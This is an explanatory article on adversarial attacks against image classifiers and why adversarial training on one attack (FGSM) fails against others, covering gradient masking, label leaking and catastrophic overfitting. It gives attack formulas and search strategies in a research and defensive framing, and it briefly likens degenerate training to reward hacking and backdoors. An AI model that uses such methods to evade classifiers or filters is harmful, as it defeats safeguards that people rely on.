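# Why hardening a classifier against one adversarial attack fails when the attacker changes the attack

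## Background: attacks, perturbation sets and the order of moves

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually by a change too small to alter what a person sees. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Hardening a classifier means changing it, or adding something to it, so that a given attack succeeds less often. A defence is a particular way of doing this.

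Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence against adversarial attacks. Typically, the classifier holds up well against the attack its designers had in mind, but its accuracy falls sharply when someone changes that attack's settings or runs a different attack. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure exactly.

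### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A modern image classifier is a neural network. It takes an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes a score for each class. These scores, $Z(x)$, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. The network's parameters $\theta$, often millions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how it computes $Z(x)$ from $x$.

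The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong a network with parameters $\theta$ is on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training uses it to move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

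An attacker can use the same calculus to change the image while keeping the parameters fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss of GoogLeNet, a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. The network's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon". A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, and surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint them.

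Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such small changes to the large number of pixels in an image. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, then adding $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracting it from every input with a negative weight raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, weights of about 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the total rises by about 10.5, though no single input has changed visibly. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

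### Measuring the change

To say that a change is small one needs a measure of size. Write $\delta$ for the change, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. Three measures are common:

- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one number: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- $L_2$, ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
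- $L_1$, the sum of all the changes: $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$.

Changing one pixel value by +0.03 and another by −0.04 produces a perturbation of size 0.04 in $L_\infty$, 0.05 in $L_2$ and 0.07 in $L_1$. None of these norms matches human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but used such norms anyway, mostly because earlier work had. Protection under one norm does not necessarily extend to the others.

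### Three attacks

The method that turned the panda into a gibbon is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $\varepsilon$ is the $L_\infty$ limit. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. A last step clips the result to the valid range of pixel values. The attack requires one gradient computation.

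For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the $L_\infty$ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network's loss is not linear in its input, so the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and a single long step can land on an input that doesn't fool the network.

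Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, so $x + S$ is the set of allowed images, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns any image that has strayed outside to the nearest allowed one. For an $L_\infty$ limit this just means clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of where it began. The search usually starts from a random point in $x + S$, and an attacker with time to spare restarts it from several. (Despite the name, this version climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

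Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the highest loss within it, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the desired mistake, a target class $t$, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Their $L_2$ version searches for a list of numbers $w$ that minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right),$$

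$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The altered image is $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and no clipping is necessary. The left-hand term of the sum is the squared size of the change. The function $f$ compares the highest logit among the other classes with the target's logit, and it decreases until the target leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ any lead is enough, and a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident misclassification. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the misclassification term relative to the size of the change, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. They tried seven candidates for $f$ on the same network and over the same space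 of images, and the best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst.

### One search, or everything the attacker may do

The perturbation set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make. An attack is a procedure for choosing one of those changes.

FGSM and PGD try only a tiny fraction of the images in the perturbation set. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. A limit of 8 brightness steps up or down gives each number up to 17 possible values, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ allowed images around a single photograph, a number with about 3,780 digits. FGSM produces one of these images, and PGD with 20 steps passes through about twenty.

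Two different quantities therefore go by the name of robust accuracy. Let $a(x,y)$ be the image that attack $a$ produces from $x$. Accuracy against that attack is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_a = \Pr\left[\,C(a(x,y)) = y\,\right],$$

the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack has run. Worst-case accuracy over the set is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_S = \Pr\left[\,C(x+\delta) = y \text{ for every } \delta \in S\,\right].$$

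An image counts towards $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ only if no allowed change fools the classifier. If attack $a$ makes only allowed changes, every image that counts towards $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ also counts towards $\mathrm{Acc}_a$. Hence $\mathrm{Acc}_S \le \mathrm{Acc}_a$, so accuracy against one such attack can overstate worst-case accuracy but never understate it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stated the same inequality in terms of loss and called the gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack. For the defence PixelDefend, accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to less than 10% under a stronger search of the same perturbation set. A few thousand fresh images give an unbiased estimate of ordinary test accuracy, and adding more images improves that estimate but does not close the gap between $\mathrm{Acc}_a$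 and $\mathrm{Acc}_S$, because that gap comes from the attack's incomplete search.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one hardened CIFAR-10 network against several attacks, using the same perturbation set, with a limit of 8 brightness steps, for each. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, and 46.8% under a 30-step search with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and it could well be lower, because images that survive one search may not survive another.

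A successful attack thus proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not rule one out. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A certificate, a mathematical proof that no change in $S$ alters the output, would show this. Without one, robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks someone has tried.

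### Adversarial training

The most direct way to harden a classifier is to train it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The loop runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images $x$ with correct labels $y$.
2. Run an attack on each image against the network as it now stands, to get $x + \delta$.
3. Compute the loss on $x + \delta$, with $y$ still as the right answer.
4. Move the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
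5. Go back to step 1 with a new batch. The attack runs afresh each time, because the network has changed.

Mądry and colleagues gave the loop a goal that does not mention any attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over images and labels. The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, is the search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss small. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change to that image fools the classifier, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one.

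But the attack in step 2 of the loop only approximates the maximum. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that for smooth functions a step which lowers the loss at the exact worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that its conditions do not quite hold for neural networks, because the networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. If the attack stops well short of the maximum, the theorem gives no assurance. Training then lowers the loss at the points the attack reaches, but other points in $S$ may stay as bad as before.

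The result therefore depends on how well the search finds high-loss perturbations. In 2017 the evidence for PGD was encouraging. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with far higher loss. Their CIFAR-10 training used 7 PGD steps per image, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of one. Training with FGSM takes only two, but FGSM is a poor substitute for PGD when $\varepsilon$ is large.

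### Who moves last

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and perturbation set. With white-box access, the attacker has the network, its parameters and the details of any defence. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker must then either estimate gradients from those outputs or mount a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on a separate model and using them against the target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) adds an intermediate gray-box case, in which the attacker knows, for example, the type of model but not its parameters.

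A hardened model's accuracy can depend heavily on the attacker's access to it. When Mądry and colleagues built 7-step PGD examples on an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, the hardened network classified 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% under the same attack with white-box access. Anyone who had tried only the transfer attack would have found almost no weakness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

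Researchers mostly assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, an example given by Carlini and colleagues. The rule also fits the order of events, since the defender trains and releases a classifier before the attacker studies it and chooses an attack. The min-max formula has the same order, with the maximum inside the minimum, so the attacker picks $\delta$ after the defender has picked $\theta$.

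A made-up example with two defences and two attacks shows how much this order is worth. The entries are accuracies under attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Defence 2 | 20% | 90% |

Suppose the defender commits to one defence and the attacker sees which. The attacker uses attack B against defence 1 and attack A against defence 2, and accuracy is 20% either way. If the attacker had to commit to one attack first and the defender could then choose a defence, accuracy would be 90%. A designer who tunes a defence to a known attack and reports the score is measuring this second case. The 90% is correct for an attack fixed in advance, but no real attacker has to keep to that attack.

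Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to choose the defence, and hides the result. Attack A meets defence 1 half the time and defence 2 the other half, so accuracy is $\tfrac12 \cdot 90\% + \tfrac12 \cdot 20\% = 55\%$. Accuracy is the same under attack B. If the defender instead uses defence 1 with probability $p$, accuracy is $20 + 70p$ per cent under attack A and $90 - 70p$ per cent under attack B. The lower of the two is highest at $p = \tfrac12$, so no other odds give better worst-case accuracy. The attacker can know the odds without changing this result, as long as the outcome of each toss stays hidden.

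This is standard game theory, and a general form of it applies to real classifiers. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that if the attacker is penalised even slightly for needless changes, then for any fixed classifier, some other classifier does better against the attack that is best against the first. They also proved that some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case than any given fixed classifier. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and showed that moving last then gives no advantage. In the table, an attacker who had to go first could choose A or B with equal probability and hold the defender to 55%.

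The 55% is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success will eventually meet the weaker defence, and accuracy falls back to 20% or below. Second, the table covers only two attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) extends it to more published attacks and defences and solves for the best odds by linear programming, but the solution holds only for the attacks on its list. A new attack C that beats both defences would add a column to the table, and the perturbation set leaves room for many more attacks.

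### From spam filters to neural networks

People who ran spam filters knew about the problem before anyone studied it in images. Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial inputs to 2004, ten years before it became fashionable, when *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, treated filtering as a game. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their messages, engineers adjusted the filters, and the spammers moved on to other tricks. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to each change to a message, computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it past a standard filter, and then built the filter that was best against exactly those changes. It did far better than the standard one. But as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) points out, each side in this scheme adapts only once, and the filter moves last. Real spammers kept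 adapting. In 2005 they began putting their text into pictures, and when filters learned to read the pictures, they added noise to make the text harder to read automatically.

Dalvi and colleagues had also assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and showed how to reverse-engineer a linear filter well enough to attack it. These attacks dealt with fairly simple models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks. After each step, the method projected the result back if it lay beyond a maximum distance from the original file, as PGD does.

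Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the subject to deep image classifiers and named adversarial examples. They altered photographs imperceptibly until AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled every one an ostrich. Many adversarial examples built on one network also fooled others with a different design or different training data. Random noise is a poor way to find such images. On handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly under noise strong enough to make them barely readable, but it classified none correctly after deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

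Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples, but their method of finding them was slow. FGSM made such training much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean images and FGSM images. When tested against FGSM, the same attack used in training, the network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

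## Training on a one-step attack

Two years after the experiment on handwritten digits, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, including Goodfellow, tried the same kind of training on full-size photographs. They also tested the resulting classifier against an attack that takes more steps.

### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network called Inception v3 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their training attack was a close relative of FGSM. It finds the class $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability, and takes one step towards it:

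$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})).$$

The loss here measures error relative to the wrong class, so the attack subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of the photographs in each batch with altered versions. They drew $\varepsilon$ at random for each altered photograph, up to 16 brightness steps, because networks trained with one fixed $\varepsilon$ were robust only to that value.

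The table gives the share of photographs that each network classified correctly, with $\varepsilon = 16$ for the attacks.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| The same attack, iterated | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| FGSM, iterated | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Iterated FGSM reduced the hardened network's accuracy to 1.5%, slightly below the undefended network's. It uses the same perturbation set, target class and gradient formula as the training attack, but takes 20 steps of one brightness level each. Judging by the first two rows alone, adversarial training seemed to have almost solved the problem while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than one point.

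Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't help. Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work a year later, on much smaller images. Kurakin's group did find it reassuring that iterated examples transferred less well than one-step examples. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56 to 58% also fooled another copy trained from a different random start. The share was 41 to 46% for iterated FGSM and only 13 to 15% for the iterated version of the training attack. An attacker without access to the network would therefore do best with one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

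### Label leaking

After training on ordinary FGSM, the network classified 87.0% of FGSM images correctly at $\varepsilon = 16$ but only 76.6% of clean photographs, even though FGSM is designed to cause mistakes.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The FGSM formula contains the correct label $y$, so the pattern it adds to a photograph depends on that label. Suppose that during training the network's gradients come to have one faint texture for photographs of dogs and another for cats. FGSM then adds the dog texture to every photograph of a dog, and the network can classify the image by its texture, which is easier than recognising a dog. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

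The effect vanished when they used the least likely class instead of the true label. Accuracy under attack was then 72.0%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%. The effect also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. They also found leaked labels in the handwritten-digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, but in at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to be noticeable among the many errors the attack still caused.

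Anyone who tests such a network with FGSM should therefore give the attack the network's own predicted label. But label leaking does not explain the table above, because the network there was trained on an attack that never used the correct label, and the iterated attack still defeated it.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offered an explanation that does not depend on labels. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst loss in the perturbation set. With FGSM in the inner loop, it minimises this instead:

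$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\right].$$

The parameters $\theta$ determine both the loss at the altered image and, through the gradient, which altered image the attack produces. Each change of parameters can therefore also change the altered image the network is trained on, whereas in ordinary training the images stay fixed.

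For one training image, this works as follows.

1. FGSM computes the gradient at $x$ and takes a single long step in the direction of its signs.
2. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss at the point where the step lands.
3. One kind of adjustment lowers the loss throughout the perturbation set. Another bends the loss near $x$, so that the step lands somewhere harmless and high-loss points elsewhere in the set stay as they were.
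4. The training loss falls in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the first.

Write $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ for the image that FGSM produces. A sufficiently flexible network can then reach a training loss near zero in a robust way,

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0,$$

or in a way that Tramèr and colleagues called degenerate,

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx 0 \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

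They compared the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### A worked example in one direction

Take one image and consider only the changes along a single fixed pattern of pluses and minuses. Let $r$ run from −1 to 1, where $r = 1$ moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ along the pattern and $r = -1$ moves it by the full $\varepsilon$ the other way. Suppose the loss is

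$$L(r) = 0.1 + 0.2\,r(1-r)(1+8r).$$

| $r$ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.064 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.648 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.9 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

The slope is $L'(r) = 0.2 + 2.8r - 4.8r^2$, which is 0.2 at the original image. Because the slope there is positive, FGSM steps to $r = 1$, where the loss is 0.1 and the network still gives the correct class a probability of 90%. At $r = -1$, the loss is 2.9 and that probability is about 5.5%. In a ten-class problem, some other class must then have a higher probability, so the network misclassifies that image. Training on the FGSM image does not correct this error, because the loss at $r = 1$ is already low and the attack never reaches $r = -1$.

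More steps do not help an attack that starts from the original image. It climbs in small steps to a local maximum at $r = 0.648$ and stops there with a loss of 0.38, where the correct class still has a probability of 68%. The starting point matters more than the number of steps because the loss has a local minimum at about $r = -0.064$. The slope is negative below that point, so an attack that starts there moves left and ends at $r = -1$, while an attack that starts above it ends at the local maximum.

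A start drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lies below −0.064 with probability $(1 - 0.064)/2$, or about 46.8%. The probability that ten independent restarts all start above −0.064 is $0.532^{10}$, or about 0.2%. So the attack succeeds about 99.8% of the time on an image where FGSM always fails.

An attacker can succeed half the time with a single gradient by first spending half the budget on a random move, to $r = 0.5$ or $r = -0.5$, and then computing the slope. At $r = -0.5$ the slope is −2.4, so a step with the remaining budget reaches $r = -1$ and the attack succeeds. At $r = 0.5$ the slope is 0.4, so the step reaches $r = 1$ and the attack fails.

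The 99.8% overstates how well random restarts work in general, because this example has only one direction. A random start in a CIFAR-10 image changes 3,072 numbers independently, and most of those changes cancel out along any particular pattern. The typical net movement is about 0.01 on the scale of $r$, too small to reach −0.064. Random starts can still work on real networks because there are many directions to try and the misleading curvature can lie very close to the image.

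### A random step, and examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the loss reached by one-step and iterated attacks on 1,000 test photographs. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterated attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine of the angle between the two attacks' perturbations, a measure of their similarity, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, but they had become a poor guide to where the loss was high.

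They then tried the random half-step from the worked example on 10,000 test photographs. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon/2$ at random, computes one gradient at the altered photograph, and moves each value by another $\varepsilon/2$ in the direction the gradient gives. The total change is no larger than before.

| Attack with $\varepsilon = 16/256$ | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training |
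|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The 26.6% error was close to the 22.0% this network made on clean photographs, but taking a random half-step first raised it to 64.8%. Against the ordinary network, the gradient at the original photograph gave a better first move than a random direction, as one would expect, but against the hardened network it gave a worse one.

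Transfer attacks were also more effective than the direct attack. Examples built on three undefended networks caused the hardened network to misclassify 35 to 36% of photographs, compared with 26.6% for examples built on the hardened network itself. An attacker therefore did better without seeing the hardened network's parameters. This is a symptom of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist. Some defences mask gradients by design, but here the masking was an unintended result of training. The result also removed the reassurance that Kurakin and colleagues had drawn from transfer.

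Tramèr and colleagues built one-step adversarial examples on the hardened Inception v3 and tested them on an undefended network, Inception v4, which misclassified 31.1% of them. It misclassified 39.2% of the examples built on an ordinary Inception v3. If the hardened network had only learned to classify strong adversarial examples, the examples built on it should have stayed strong against other networks. They became weaker, so training had made the attack less effective at generating adversarial examples as well as teaching the network to resist it.

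The pattern recurred on handwritten digits, where Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted label in FGSM to rule out label leaking. One hardened network misclassified 3.7% of direct FGSM images, 17.1% when a random step came first, and 29.3% of images transferred from another network. A network that randomly dropped part of its input during training showed no such gap, probably because the dropping made the training examples more varied.

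A digit classifier trained instead on the attack with the random step scored above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial training examples from other networks whose parameters stay fixed, so training cannot make those examples weaker. This lowered the hardened Inception v3's worst error over a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. But when the attacker had the network's parameters, the iterated attack and the random half-step succeeded about as often as before.

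### Catastrophic overfitting

After this, FGSM seemed unsuitable for training. But it takes little compute, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried it again in *Fast Is Better than Free*, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They varied the attack's starting point and step size, then tested each network with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
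|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues pick the random point from anywhere in the perturbation set, whereas Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel value by exactly half the limit. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on handwritten digits over ten runs, the older one averaged 34.58% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and theirs averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

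The zeros in the table result from a sudden collapse during training. Robust accuracy climbs for some epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then drops to zero within an epoch or two, while accuracy against the training attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones, but here PGD defeats the network on the training images too, so the network has overfitted to the training attack.

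Their explanation was that the training examples cover too little of the perturbation set. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, or occasionally by zero. A very long step from a random point ends at the same extremes after clipping. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, many of the pixel changes it found were between zero and $\varepsilon$ in size, which the training attack had never produced.

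One-step training can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues tested two small digit-recognising networks with exact verification, which proves for each image whether any allowed change can fool the network. With changes limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained with FGSM from random starting points was proved robust on 96.8% of test images, and the one trained with PGD on 96.7%. One-step training fails when it can lower the loss at the points the attack reaches while leaving the network vulnerable to other allowed changes.

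As a simple safeguard, they also suggested running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping when accuracy suddenly falls. With this check, training on FGSM started from the original image gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD instead of zero. Stopping early preserves the robustness gained before the collapse, but it does not let training continue.

### Keeping the gradient straight

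In 2020 Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy, GradAlign, aimed at the bending itself. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe it as a direct penalty on misalignment between gradients at neighbouring points. In symbols, training adds to the loss the term

$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the perturbation set and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, the cosine would be 1 and the penalty zero. FGSM would then find the exact worst case. In the worked example, the slope at a random $r$ has the opposite sign to the slope at the original image about 64% of the time. The cosine is then −1 and the penalty reaches its maximum of $2\lambda$. A network can no longer hide a high loss behind a bend without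 paying for the bend.

Computing the penalty is slow because it requires differentiating through a gradient. In Pan and Yao's comparison, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, while plain FGSM training took 33. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, GradAlign took about 10 hours, two hours longer than the multi-step PGD training that fast methods are meant to replace.

The penalty doesn't always prevent the collapse, either. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared remedies on CIFAR-10 with the limit doubled to 16/255. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, ending at 69.51% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD.

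### Accounts from 2026

In 2026 researchers were still proposing new explanations of catastrophic overfitting. These focus variously on the shape of the loss, the pattern in the perturbations and the path of the parameters, but they may well describe the same event.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network, trained with a step of 8/255, using FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller step would normally do less harm. When they reversed the direction of the step, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They called this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to do well at the distance where the training attack lands, while the loss rises and falls in between. Kurakin and colleagues had found a milder form of this in 2016, when training with a fixed $\varepsilon$ gave robustness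 only to that $\varepsilon$.

The remedy, also called SORA, chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient where the attack starts, $p$ its signs, and $g'$ the gradient at the altered image. The next step size is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a constant, 0.02 in their experiments, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is twice the perturbation limit. If the loss is linear, $g' = g$, the fraction $p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$ equals 1, and the method takes the largest step available. In the worked example the slope is 0.2 at the start and −1.8 where FGSM lands. The fraction is −9, so $\alpha^*$ is 0.002, about half a brightness level. In practice SORA averages the fraction over recent batches, and it gives each pixel value a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ so that the network never sees one fixed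 distance.

Training already computes both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation. In one run, the cosine similarity between them began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. A related method adds a class-specific pattern to every image in a dataset and leaves the labels correct. A network trained on that dataset learns the patterns and little else. They argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this effect, in which FGSM itself supplies the pattern.

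For example, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from random starting points, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The final network scored 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% against FGSM and 0.00% against PGD. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the final network scored higher on FGSM images (47.41%) than on clean ones (39.40%), as in label leaking. To test for a trigger, they tracked the average perturbation for each class during training and penalised perturbations that came close to it. The CIFAR-10 network then scored 33.99% against 10-step PGD, and its accuracy against FGSM fell to a believable 44.15%.

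This is decent evidence that a class-specific pattern plays some part in the collapse, but weaker evidence that the pattern causes it, because quite different penalties also prevent the collapse, including one of their own that acts only on unusually large weights. In another training method they tested, class-specific patterns made up only a small part of the perturbations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, a network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This would fit the analogy, since a network that relies on a class-specific pattern would hardly need shared features, but their loss could equally be a by-product of the collapse.

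Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network's parameters during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network much more often, and found that within 100 batches PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero.

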